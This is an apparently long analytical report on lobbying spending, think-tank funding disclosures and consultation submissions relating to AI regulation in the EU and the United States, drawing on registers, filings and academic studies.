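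Trends in meetings are hard to interpret because the Commission has changed what it publishes. In early 2025 it extended its disclosure rules from about 400 top officials to about 1,500 and began publishing minutes. BusinessEurope, the main cross-industry association, had 467 recorded meetings between 2014 and February 2025, and about 600 by May 2026. The association may be meeting officials much more often, but some of the extra meetings could be ones that would previously have gone unrecorded.

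Entry logs for the Parliament's buildings are a newer source. *62,684 entries a year* (Manickawasagar, 2026), an analysis for the climate campaign group Reclaim Finance, uses a year of lobbyists' entries as evidence of private interests' influence on EU law. An entry log records that somebody entered the building, but not whether they came to discuss an amendment or attend a conference, so it is weaker evidence of access than a published record of a meeting with a named member.

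Campaigners have also counted the attendees at five "reality check" workshops that the Commission held before proposing its 2025 package of amendments to the AI Act and other digital laws. Of 138 attendees, 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations. These are probably the most informative of the access figures, because the workshops concerned a specific proposal that the Commission was still drafting.

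### The American totals

More than 500 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in the first half of 2025, according to a Financial Times analysis summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). That was about the same as a year earlier and almost twice the 2023 figure. In 2024, the consumer group Public Citizen had already noted the surge, counting more than 3,400 individual lobbyists who worked on AI during 2023.

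Since then the growth has been in spending. Outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The analysts searched the filings for words such as "artificial intelligence", "GPU" and "robotics" and added up the fees in every matching filing. Filers do not have to divide their income by issue, so if a firm earns $100,000 from a hospital chain for work on drug prices, taxes and AI, the whole amount counts as AI lobbying. Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the lobbying firm Alpine Group, told Bloomberg Government that "there is no such thing as an AI client", because every client now has some interest in it.

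The same total leaves out what companies spend on their own lobbyists. Adding the companies' own reports would count some money twice, because those reports normally include the fees companies pay to outside firms. The $130 million is therefore too high for hired lobbying on AI alone, and too low for everything that organisations with an interest in AI spend in Washington.

Some AI lobbying money comes from opponents of the AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI developers, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as the chip-maker Nvidia. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid more than Apple or Anthropic. A rise in AI lobbying spending may therefore reflect a fiercer dispute among industries as much as a stronger push by one of them.

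The developers' own filings are easier to interpret, though they cover all of a company's federal lobbying.

| Company | Period | Federal lobbying spending |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | First half of 2026 | $2.22 million |
| Nvidia | Second quarter of 2026 | $1.25 million |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2026 | $5.9 million |

The half-year figures come from Golem (2026), Nvidia's from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), and Meta's from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Anthropic's lobbying spending nearly tripled in a year and OpenAI's nearly doubled, but Meta spent more in one quarter than the two developers together did in six months. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI had a total of 307 lobbyists in early 2026, 88 of them working for Alphabet,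 according to Fortune (2026).

A good figure for the largest technology associations is harder to find. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) put the first-quarter spending of 11 technology companies and their trade associations at $20 million. Because that total combines companies and associations, it does not show how much of the industry's lobbying in Washington goes through associations, and it may count members' dues twice.

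### How the industry and the Commission read the figures

The organisations in the European rankings dispute the conclusions drawn from the totals more than the totals themselves. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, said in *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report* that her association had grown because manufacturing, defence, healthcare and other industries were becoming digital. This is plausible, and it would mean that some of the extra money represents the interests of hospitals or car makers more than Meta's. But the association's register entry records the cost of lobbying, which new members increase only if the association also lobbies more. Amazon replied that it engages on issues that matter to its customers and sellers, and works with trade associations and think tanks to do so. Companies also argue that lobbying helps lawmakers understand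 complicated markets.

The Commission had not answered the newspaper's questions when the article appeared, but it has objected to narrower claims. In October 2025 it still denied that it was considering pausing the application of the AI Act. Three weeks later it proposed the amendment that led to the duties for high-risk systems being postponed. In 2026 it also denied a report by Investigate Europe, a journalists' cooperative, that it had copied technology lobbyists' wording into rules on data centres (Agence France-Presse, 2026, *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say*).

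Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl regard the growing budgets as an investment that "is paying off". Spending did rise while the Commission was loosening digital rules, which is consistent with their view. But companies may also have spent more because the EU passed more laws that affect them, and they would have had good reason to do so even if they had lost every argument about the AI Act. The registers do not show which explanation is right.

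### What the filings leave out

An entry in the EU register lists the laws an organisation tried to influence but does not divide its costs among them. Microsoft's €7 million covers the AI Act and everything else it lobbied on, including quicker permits for data centres. Nobody can calculate from the register how much any company spent on AI rules.

Some paid advice also escapes disclosure. The defence company TurbineOne uses the Washington firm Forbes Tate Partners for its messaging on AI, but the firm has not registered to lobby for it, so the fees stay private. Political contributions and donations to think tanks do not count as lobbying in American filings. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to a fund that supports President Trump, roughly eleven times what the company reported spending on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. That gift appears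 in campaign finance records but not in lobbying filings.

Unpaid work is harder still to trace. In the EU register, volunteers should appear in an organisation's headcount, but they add little or nothing to its declared costs, so a campaign that relies on them looks smaller than it is. Lobbying of national governments is also only partly recorded. An organisation that lobbies a ministry in Paris or Berlin about an EU law should include the cost in its entry, but the register lists only meetings with the Commission and the Parliament.

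For anyone interested in AI safety, the most serious omission is the position an organisation took. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic's filing for the second quarter of 2026 listed export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among its subjects, and that the company's lobbyists met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. A company that wanted mandatory safety tests and a company that wanted to stop them could both have written "AI safety standards". Some descriptions are even vaguer. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* found that the firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck described its work for Nvidia as "related to international trade in the semiconductor industry". At about that time, lawmakers dropped a proposal that would have limited chip-makers'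 sales to China.

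## What funding and membership disclosures show

A company can spend heavily on shaping AI rules without hiring a lobbyist, by paying dues to a trade association or giving money to a think tank. The payment may appear in the payer's records, the recipient's, or neither. Researchers mapping these networks depend on what each side must publish.

### Which payments the public can see

| Disclosure | What anyone can see | Where the trail breaks |
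|---|---|---|
| A company's entry in the EU register | The associations and think tanks it belongs to | What it pays them |
| A think tank's entry in the EU register | Its total budget, and funders who give more than €10,000 and more than 10% of that budget | All smaller funders |
| US tax return of a company's charitable foundation | Each grant above $5,000 and who received it | Gifts the company makes directly |
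| US tax return of a think tank or association | Its income, its spending and the grants it makes | Normally, the names of its donors or members |
| Voluntary lists | Whatever the organisation chooses to publish | Often the sums, and donors who ask for anonymity |

The EU's 10% disclosure threshold can hide the sources of most of a think tank's income. If ten technology companies each give €450,000 to a think tank with a budget of €5 million, they supply 90% of its money, but it need not name any of them because each gives less than €500,000. If instead one company gives €600,000 and the rest of the industry gives nothing, the think tank must name that company. A think tank that gets 12% of its budget from the industry can therefore look more dependent on it than one that gets 90%.

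Membership lists include very different kinds of ties. LobbyControl's *lobby network top 20* uses the EU register to count 236 affiliations among 20 leading companies. Besides trade associations, these include think tanks such as Bruegel, the news outlets Politico and Euractiv, and a privacy conference. The total is probably a little too high because a few organisations, such as the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, appear twice under slightly different names.

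In the United States, the best records of corporate giving come from companies' charitable foundations, but a company can avoid leaving such a record by giving directly from its own funds. Matilde Bombardini, an economist who studies corporate giving, described direct donations on the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* as "a layer of data that we can't access". Some politically active nonprofits can keep the names of very large donors secret. According to Fortune (2026), Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, gave about $45 million to a nonprofit that backed Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. The gift became public only because people familiar with it talked to the Wall Street Journal.

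Voluntary lists fill some of the gaps. The Brookings Institution, a large Washington think tank, groups its donors by the amount they gave. Its *BI FY25 2nd half Contributor Update* (2026) puts Amazon and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, in the $500,000 to $999,999 band for the second half of 2025. Brookings does not let companies or governments give anonymously, but it sometimes lets other donors do so. Companies publish lists too. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* combines Google's, Facebook's and Amazon's lists for 2015 to 2021 into one database of American organisations, although Amazon had not released its 2021 list when the project announced the database.

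### Two trade associations

Researchers can easily find out who belongs to DIGITALEUROPE, but not how much each member pays. LobbyControl's list includes DIGITALEUROPE and national associations that belong to it, such as Germany's Bitkom and Britain's techUK. A company can therefore support DIGITALEUROPE and take part in its discussions both directly and through a national association. Nearly all members could accept DIGITALEUROPE's warning about Europe falling behind the United States and China, so the membership list does little to explain the warning.

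The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is an American group that also lobbies in Brussels, and its members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. SOMO traced the use of a study CCIA had paid for, which predicted that the Digital Markets Act would cause heavy losses for European businesses. Google quoted the study in lobbying material, and the Connected Commerce Council, a small-business group whose EU work Google funded, cited it when defending itself to SOMO. Officials could therefore have encountered the same study through Google itself and through two groups it helped fund.

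Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued in January 2026 that the proposal to reopen the AI Act and other digital laws was largely the result of lobbying by big technology companies and their affiliated organisations. The Business and Human Rights Centre invited eight companies and associations, including CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE, to respond to these claims. Membership records support the claim about affiliation, but they do not show whether lobbying caused the proposal.

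### A think tank with 61 listed donors

In *Our Supporters*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) lists 61 donors, one of them anonymous, that each gave it more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. They include Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The list gives no amounts, so it shows only that the donors gave more than $610,000 in total, and a reader cannot tell whether Nvidia or the railway company Norfolk Southern gave more. The Semiconductor Industry Association is also a donor, so a chip-maker may support ITIF both directly and through its dues to the association.

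Funders sometimes publish grant amounts that think tanks leave out of their own disclosures. The Hewlett Foundation (2020) reports a grant of $100,000 to ITIF over 24 months for general costs, including a new fellow working on cybersecurity and technology policy. If each of the 61 donors published a similar notice, readers could work out how much of ITIF's budget comes from AI developers.

ITIF's work often suits its technology donors. Its *Tip of the Iceberg* (2025) argues that the investments of Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft "should be praised rather than excoriated", and all five companies are on ITIF's donor list. ITIF's Center for Data Innovation published an estimate that the AI Act would cost the EU economy billions of euros.

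The donors do not always agree with one another. Disney, Universal Music and the Motion Picture Association also fund ITIF, and copyright owners often disagree with AI developers over the use of protected works to train models. A donor list is therefore a poor guide to a think tank's position on copyright, but probably a better one on issues such as the AI Act's compliance costs, where no large donor has much reason to want a stricter rule.

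### The Tony Blair Institute

The Tony Blair Institute, which the former British prime minister runs, advises governments and publishes policy papers. Its largest known donor is Larry Ellison's personal foundation, which has given or pledged at least £257 million since 2021, according to *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* (Geoghegan and Bulman, 2025). Agência Pública, a Brazilian news organisation, breaks this down into $130 million for 2021 to 2023 and $218 million in later pledges. The $130 million averages about $43 million a year, or about 30% of the institute's 2023 turnover of $145.3 million.

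In the summary of its accounts published with its *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2024* (2025), the Tony Blair Institute credits a "diversified funding model" with strengthening its independence but names no donors. By contrast, the Gates Foundation (2025) disclosed that it granted the institute $350,000 over 25 months to build up Ethiopia's national AI institute. That is about a thousandth of what Ellison's foundation has given or pledged.

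The institute's work changed as Ellison's money arrived. The share of countries where it worked that received technology-related support from it rose from one in five in 2020 to more than four in five in 2022. Journalists interviewed 29 current and former staff, most of them anonymously. Some described work that amounted to selling Oracle's technology, and two recalled that sections about risks began to disappear from their draft reports. The institute replied that it "does not advocate for Oracle's commercial interests", and that it does not get involved when governments buy technology.

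Some of the Tony Blair Institute's advice on British health data would have suited Oracle. In February 2025 Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, told Blair on stage in Dubai that National Health Service (NHS) data was too "fragmented", and two weeks later the institute used the same word about the country's data infrastructure. The shared word is weaker evidence of Ellison's influence than it seems, because the institute had already proposed a "single front door" to NHS data in May 2024. The government's ten-year plan for the NHS later included that idea, after one of the institute's directors had joined a working group advising on the plan. The institute also paid the salary of an employee, Tom Westgarth, while he worked in the small government team preparing the AI Opportunities Action Plan.

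The Tony Blair Institute's positions on AI safety rules are harder to connect to its main donor. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), its joint paper with people from industry, academia and civil society, recommended binding risk-management and reporting duties for well-resourced developers of the most advanced models. It opposed turning the UK's AI Safety Institute into a regulator. In September 2026 the institute warned governments against holding back AI but also called for a much bigger system of independent testing (Koopman, *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'*, 2026).

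These positions are only weak evidence that the institute is independent of Ellison. Oracle mainly sells databases and cloud computing, so obligations on developers of advanced models would affect it only indirectly. The institute's position on a proposal that would cost Oracle money, such as a limit on pooling health records, would be a better test.

### Do grants change what nonprofits argue?

Examining individual networks cannot show whether money made a difference. The strongest test, *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), is not about AI. It uses data on thousands of organisations and public comments on proposed US federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Companies commented most to the environmental, aviation, and food and drug regulators.

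The economists started with 1,397 companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500 and found charitable foundations for 532 of them. They took the foundations' grants from tax returns and matched recipients by name, city and state, because the returns do not give recipients' identification numbers. They then collected comments from 892 of the companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received at least one grant.

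Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair of company and nonprofit with the same pair in other years, because comparing funded with unfunded nonprofits would have been misleading. A drug company gives to health charities, and both comment on health rules, whether or not the money has any effect. In an average year, about 175 of every 100,000 possible pairs commented on the same rule. A grant in that year or the year before was associated with about 133 more per 100,000, an increase of 76%. The increase was 46% after they also allowed for years in which a company or nonprofit was unusually active. In this stricter comparison, grants made in the year after a comment had no such association, which counts against the idea that the two organisations had simply become interested in the same subject.

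The evidence that grants affect what nonprofits write is weaker. The economists scored the similarity of two comments by their vocabulary, giving more weight to unusual words. Comments from the same donor and nonprofit were more similar after a grant by 6.1% of a standard deviation, which would move a typical pair from the 50th percentile of similarity to about the 52nd if the scores follow a bell curve. The standard error is 3.5%, so the usual 95% confidence interval includes zero. Grants did not bring the comments closer in tone. The economists compared tone in case grantees were using the donor's words to argue against it, and found no sign of that. But similar vocabulary does not prove that the two wanted the same rule.

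They also looked at what agencies did with the comments. When a recent grantee commented on the same rule, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was 16% of a standard deviation closer to the company's comment. Among agencies that regularly name commenters, the company was also more than twice as likely to be mentioned in these cases. Including the other agencies makes the citation results much smaller, and some are no longer statistically significant. Love's study of federal rules, mentioned earlier, found that agencies often cite comments without changing the binding text, so these results are evidence of attention more than influence.

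Companies gave about $251 million a year to nonprofits that commented on the same rules as they did, nearly half of what they spent lobbying the same agencies. Much of this giving was probably ordinary philanthropy. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), a companion study, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated.

The 76% figure can't be reliably applied to AI think tanks. Research and policy groups commented more often than other nonprofits but seemed to respond less to grants, although the evidence for that difference is marginal. The data also exclude companies' direct gifts, and the technology donors ITIF lists are mostly companies rather than foundations. Bertrand and colleagues suspect that companies use direct gifts for the support they would most like to hide, in which case the effect could be larger.

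### Buying agreement or choosing those who agree

Two explanations fit the results of *Hall of Mirrors*. Nonprofits may change what they argue in return for money, which the paper calls "comments-for-sale". Or companies may give money to nonprofits that already agree with them, so that those nonprofits can afford to comment. Either would produce more joint comments after a grant. According to the paper, the second explanation would require unusually precise targeting to account for the closer wording, but the paper does not rule it out. The result about wording is also the least secure of its main findings.

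Leaked documents and press reports from other industries include examples of funding that depended on the recipient's support and of funding that went to researchers whose work already suited the funder. A Florida electricity company gave $225,000 to the state branch of the civil rights group NAACP, which then filed comments taken word for word from the company's lobbying material. The branch's director later said it had been clear that the money depended on supporting the utilities. Mobil's foundation recommended a $15,000 grant to a marine research station in Bermuda partly because one scientist's findings were already "generally quite supportive of oil industry activities".

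In disputes over technology rules, the organisations mostly deny that their funders determine their positions. ITIF denies that its conclusions depend on its donors, and also told SOMO that it had criticised large technology companies. ACT | The App Association, which speaks for small software firms and gets most of its money from Apple, said that sponsors have no input into or authority over its positions. Allied for Startups, which Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft fund, said much the same.

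Such denials do not answer SOMO's argument, which is about how companies choose whom to fund. A more persuasive reply would show that a large donor kept funding a think tank that had opposed it on something important.

The replies collected by the Business and Human Rights Centre are also mostly denials. Six companies and ten associations had the chance to answer a Corporate Europe Observatory report on lobbying against the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law. Nine rejected the claims, including DIGITALEUROPE and Chamber of Progress, an American technology association. CCIA declined to comment, and six did not respond, among them Google and Meta. Their silence is not an admission, but it leaves outsiders without an answer from the only parties that could say what they paid for.

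As the earlier example of 30 think tanks illustrated, a funder that chooses its allies can mislead officials even if its money changes nobody's mind. The same applies to the philanthropists who fund AI safety groups. Funding can also lead to access to officials without affecting what a think tank writes. In September 2021, while EU lawmakers were negotiating the Digital Markets Act, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank that Apple funds, invited the EU's justice commissioner to an off-the-record dinner discussion with Apple.

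A researcher would need to compare an AI think tank's positions before and after a company's first gift to separate the two explanations. ITIF's list covers only the latest year, so she would have to check archived copies to find when Anthropic, for example, first appeared on it.

Money can change who works at an organisation, so even a clear shift in its position would not prove that anyone had sold an opinion. Some staff left the Tony Blair Institute because of Ellison's influence, while former McKinsey consultants took senior posts. Current staff may sincerely believe what they write.

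## What consultation submissions show

Consultation submissions are more direct evidence of what an organisation wants from a rule than funding records, because the organisation states its position in writing under its own name. Funding records can link a think tank to a company without showing what either wants. Submissions also come from small groups that never appear in a lobbying register.

### Who responds

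In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) sorted the responses to three governments' AI consultations. Australia's industry department published a discussion paper on responsible AI in 2023. In February 2024, the U.S. National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked about advanced models that anyone can download. Colombia's science ministry asked about a roadmap for ethical AI and received only 73 responses, 42 of them from academics. The ministry's form collected details such as ethnicity and sex rather than focusing on employers, so it is hard to tell which responses were sent on behalf of an organisation.

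| Respondent | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 161 | 241 |
| Companies | 106 | 30 |
| Think tanks, universities and research institutes | 66 | 25 |
| Non-profits and charities | 65 | 17 |
| Trade associations | 30 | 9 |
| Government bodies and others | 19 | 4 |
| Total published | 447 | 326 |

The mix of respondents in Australia and the United States looks very different when individuals are included, but similar when only organisations are counted. Trade associations make up about 10.5% of organisations in both countries, and companies make up 37% in Australia and 35% in the United States. These shares are a poor guide to each group's weight, because one association may represent hundreds of companies, some of which also file their own responses.

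Besides inviting written responses, the Australian government held three roundtables with a minister. Attending one probably gave a participant more influence than a written submission. The government did not release the names of the 64 people who attended, so nobody outside it can tell how many represented associations.

American rulemaking in general leans further towards business. The legal scholars Rossi and Stack (2023) report that many proposed rules attract no comments at all from individuals or from groups representing workers, consumers or the environment. When such groups file detailed comments, comments from companies and trade associations often dwarf theirs. AI proposals seem to draw comments from a wider range of people, perhaps because the press covers AI heavily.

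The number of individual comments can be misleading too. Tran and colleagues found two almost identical comments on federal AI policy, one from an animation artist and the other from the owner of a small business with clients in entertainment. Both began by describing an "everyday American" and warned about OpenAI and Google. Somebody presumably supplied a template, and that source is harder to identify than an association that signs its own letter.

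### What companies and associations ask for

The best evidence on positions on AI regulation comes from the European Commission's 2020 consultation, held a year before it proposed the AI Act. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) started with 1,216 responses and dropped 460 that did not identify the respondent, 132 from private citizens and 119 from outside the EU. About 40% of the remaining 505 came from companies and business associations.

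The Commission asked respondents to rate statements from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). Tallberg and his co-authors averaged six ratings of possible harms, such as discrimination and safety risks, into a score for concern, and six ratings of mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping, into a score for strictness.

| Respondent | Concern about AI | Preferred strictness |
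|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other (unions, public authorities) | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were the least worried group and wanted the lightest rules, but on average they still rated mandatory requirements as important. Technology companies and associations wanted rules about as strict as other businesses did (4.06 against 4.22, a difference that could easily be chance). The gap between businesses and other respondents was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

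These scores probably overstate business support for regulation. One of the six requirements was clear liability and safety rules, and a company that wants narrow liability has good reason to call clear rules very important. The written comments are more revealing. CCIA's European branch warned that strict liability for AI "would have a chilling effect on innovation", and DIGITALEUROPE asked the Commission to "avoid burdensome requirements" for companies that sell worldwide.

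Companies and their associations gave similar answers on strictness, and companies were slightly less concerned about AI. If associations settled on whatever their most reluctant member would accept, we would expect them to score lower than companies, so these results count a little against that idea. The test is weak because Tallberg and colleagues compared averages and did not match associations with their own members. An association can also agree that human oversight is important without deciding who should pay for it.

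The consultation also took place more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. None of the twelve questions concerned tests for dangerous capabilities or limits on developing the most advanced models, so the scores cannot show how associations would have responded to such proposals.

Many respondents attached position papers, and these divide less neatly by type of organisation. *What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, grouped 326 of them by the themes they stressed. Companies and business associations wrote about 70% of the papers in the group most concerned with proportionate and workable rules. But they also wrote about one in seven papers in the group that stressed fundamental rights, and the largest group, which focused on how to design and run the rules, came from a mix of companies, universities, campaigners and public authorities. Lake's method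 recognised a theme in only about 9% of sentences, so it may have missed demands phrased indirectly or in technical language.

Language models can now analyse far larger consultations. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, used one to label the topics in 4,322 responses to the consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, the planned EU consumer law. That consultation was not about AI rules, but they designed the method to work on any consultation. The model had to support every topic with at least one passage copied word for word from the response, and it produced 15,368 topic labels and 20,951 quotations. A reader can, for example, select business associations and manipulative interface design and go straight to what the associations wrote about it.

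When Bertaglia and colleagues checked the quotations against the originals, 99.1% matched, leaving about 190 that the model may have invented. A genuine quotation can still carry the wrong label, and they have not yet evaluated the labels systematically. They also warn that the software that selects paragraphs for analysis handles tables and itemised policy recommendations poorly. Associations often put their actual demands in such lists. A topic also doesn't show an association's position, since one that praises a duty and one that attacks it would appear under the same heading.

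### What evidence they cite

Tran and colleagues counted the sources that commenters offered in support, without analyzing what the commenters wanted. They searched the Federal Register, the U.S. government's official journal, for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "large language model". They kept 40 dockets from the 208 results. Dockets are the public files that agencies open for proposed rules and requests for information.

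The 40 dockets had drawn 13,698 comments, probably most of them in response to a single request for ideas for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses to that request. The researchers removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about 80% of which came from individuals. They also removed unreadable files, appended reports and articles, and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments. The results therefore describe people and organisations that wrote longer comments, and leave out most of the public.

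The researchers then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract citations from links, footnotes and reference lists. They compared its output with 4,813 passages they had marked by hand. Depending on the kind of passage, 80% to 82% of what the model extracted was correct, and it found 81% to 90% of what the researchers had marked. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal citations, government documents and websites, first with simple rules and then with a second model and manual checks. Websites, which ranged from news reports to company blogs, made up 54% of the 26,540 citations.

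Tran and colleagues also sorted the commenters into six types. The tool that classified organisations was right about 84 of the 100 it was tested on. Its mistakes probably make the groups look more alike than they are.

The regression compares each type of commenter with businesses, the largest group, with 709 comments. It holds comment length constant and allows for some organisations commenting repeatedly and some dockets inviting more citations than others. The results are rate ratios, meaning the number of citations expected from one group divided by the number expected from businesses in otherwise similar comments. A ratio of 1 means no difference, 2 means twice as many citations and 0.5 means half as many.

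A business comment of typical length would have about 4.0 citations. A comment of the same length from a trade association or coalition would have 1.67 times as many, or about 6.7. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 1.33 to 2.08, which corresponds to about 5.3 to 8.3 citations.

| Commenter | Expected citations | All sources | Websites | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
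|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 4.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.67 | 1.73 | 1.13* | 2.29 | 3.33 |
| Civil society | 9.3 | 2.32 | 2.55 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| University | 9.6 | 2.40 | 1.52* | 8.16 | 1.59* | 1.19* |
| Government | 8.6 | 2.15 | 1.63* | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84* |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

*Not statistically different from businesses.

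The ratio of 3.33 for legal sources reflects a small absolute difference, because businesses hardly cite any. The regression implies about one legal citation in every 12 business comments of typical length, and one in every three or four from associations. The coefficients in the paper's appendix imply slightly different ratios, about 3.1 for legal sources and 2.1 for government documents, but the overall pattern is the same.

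The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture, since businesses cite fewer sources than any other organised group. This counts against the view that companies bury officials in scientific papers, but it counts less against Wagner's theory, which is about volume. Holding length constant removes much of what she worries about, because it treats a company that files 80 pages as if it had filed eight. Each doubling in length multiplied the expected citations by about 2.4, so an association whose comment was twice the typical length would cite about 16 sources, four times as many as a typical business comment. The researchers also dropped appended reports, so they would have missed a commissioned study that an association attached to its letter.

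### Do companies and associations divide the work?

Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their trade associations divide the work, with companies writing comments that rely on informal sources and associations arguing from law and official documents. This makes economic sense because legal research costs about the same whether one company uses it or two hundred do. Members could share that cost through their dues and write their own comments about their products.

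The numbers fit this account but do not establish it. They compare the average company with the average association, and many of the companies may not belong to any of the associations. Civil society groups also cite 2.2 times as much law as companies do, and a division of labour with business is not a plausible explanation for that. Associations do stand out in their mix of sources, since they cite much more law than companies but about the same amount of research.

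Another explanation is that associations are preparing for court. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research on American rulemaking in which organised interests submitted enormous comments, apparently "packing the record" for later lawsuits. An association that expects to challenge a rule has a reason to cite statutes and precedents whatever its members write. The two explanations are compatible, since members might leave the legal argument to the association because it will be the one to sue.

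A better test would follow individual companies. If companies and their associations divide the work, a company should cite less law in dockets where its own association also comments than in dockets where the association stays silent. If associations are just more legalistic, the company's citations should not change. Researchers could take memberships from the associations' websites and compare the same company-association pairs across dockets, much as Bertrand and her co-authors compared companies with the nonprofits those companies funded.

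When the researchers included citations to an organisation's own website, associations were no less likely than businesses to cite themselves. Six of the 38 commenters who cited themselves most were associations or coalitions. Associations and coalitions rarely cited their own research, which made up only seven of the 443 research works they cited, or 1.6%, compared with 15.6% for businesses and 40.3% for universities. This low share doesn't show that associations rely on independent research, because few of them employ scientists and so they have little research of their own to cite.

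The measure would also miss an association that cites a study by one of its own members. It counts a self-citation only if the source is on the commenter's own website or an author's institution matches the commenter in a registry of research organisations. A paper by Google researchers counts as a self-citation when Google cites it, but as outside evidence when an association that Google belongs to cites it. The measure would also miss a study that an association commissions and a consultancy publishes. The 1.6% is therefore a minimum for research linked to the association, and the true share could be many times higher.

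An association that cites a member's paper can also make weak evidence look stronger. Companies cited 117 works by their own researchers, of which 75 were preprints, papers that had not been peer-reviewed when the company cited them. An official reading a company's letter can see that the company is citing itself, but the same paper can look like independent support in an association's letter.

Checking author affiliations in those 443 works against the associations' membership lists would show how often this happens. The researchers would also need a baseline, because large AI developers publish much of the research in the field. If 20% of the papers cited by associations came from their members, but 20% of the papers cited by universities came from the same companies, the associations would not be favouring their members.

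### Whether officials act on submissions

The most recent broad evidence on American rules comes from Love, who found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. According to Tran and colleagues, Love also found that agencies often cite comments they go on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. A company or association cited in the government's explanation of a rule may therefore have had its position rejected.

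Levin (2025), writing in the Yale Law Journal's online forum, explains that about a decade ago the Supreme Court described considering and responding to comments as a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act. The comments an agency cites may therefore partly show which objections it thought risky to leave unanswered.

Commenters seem to have fared better in an older study, *When Will They Listen?*, from the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University. It found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often. Agencies answered comments about a rule's legal foundation in much more detail than other comments, but rarely changed the policy in response.

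The 42% and Love's remaining third measure different things. Suppose an agency receives 100 comments on ten issues. Thirty attack a deadline, and the other 70 cover the remaining nine issues. If the agency cites all 100 comments but changes only the deadline, 30% of its citations come with a change, but only 10% of the issues led to one. Neither figure shows that the comments caused the changes.

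If the Mercatus result on legal arguments holds for AI rules, the legal sources that trade associations cite much more often than companies do will bring them long replies but few concessions. Legal arguments could still be worthwhile if the association later wins in court, or if the prospect of a lawsuit makes the agency more cautious when it drafts its next proposal. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency valued comments with data and technical recommendations. That preference would favour universities and civil society groups, although officials may overstate their interest in evidence.

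Studies disagree about whether businesses have more influence than other commenters. Early research found little sign that they do, but later work with more data found that well-resourced groups, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules.

Little of this carries over to AI, because many AI dockets never produced a rule. An agency has a duty to respond to comments when it makes a rule, but not when it only asks for information. The AI Action Plan was a strategy, and a later request on federal research priorities, which drew 333 responses, was for a NITRD strategic plan. Tran and colleagues could not test whether citations influenced regulators, since many of the proposals and requests had led to no regulation. If an association urges an agency not to regulate and no rule appears, the association may look successful even though the agency may never have intended to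 write one.

The Action Plan shows how easily a match between submissions and policy can mislead. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used software that groups words into topics to compare the submissions with the finished plan. Individuals were strongly concerned about AI's effects on people's lives, while other groups wrote more about developing the technology. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policy and development, and individuals' concerns featured less.

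Companies did not necessarily shape the plan, because the administration may have agreed with them from the start. The executive order behind the plan dates from January 2025, nearly two months before comments closed. NITRD said the order aimed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to spare companies unnecessary burdens. The topics that Karakanta and colleagues measured are also so broad that a company that wants security rules and one that opposes them can count as having the same concern.

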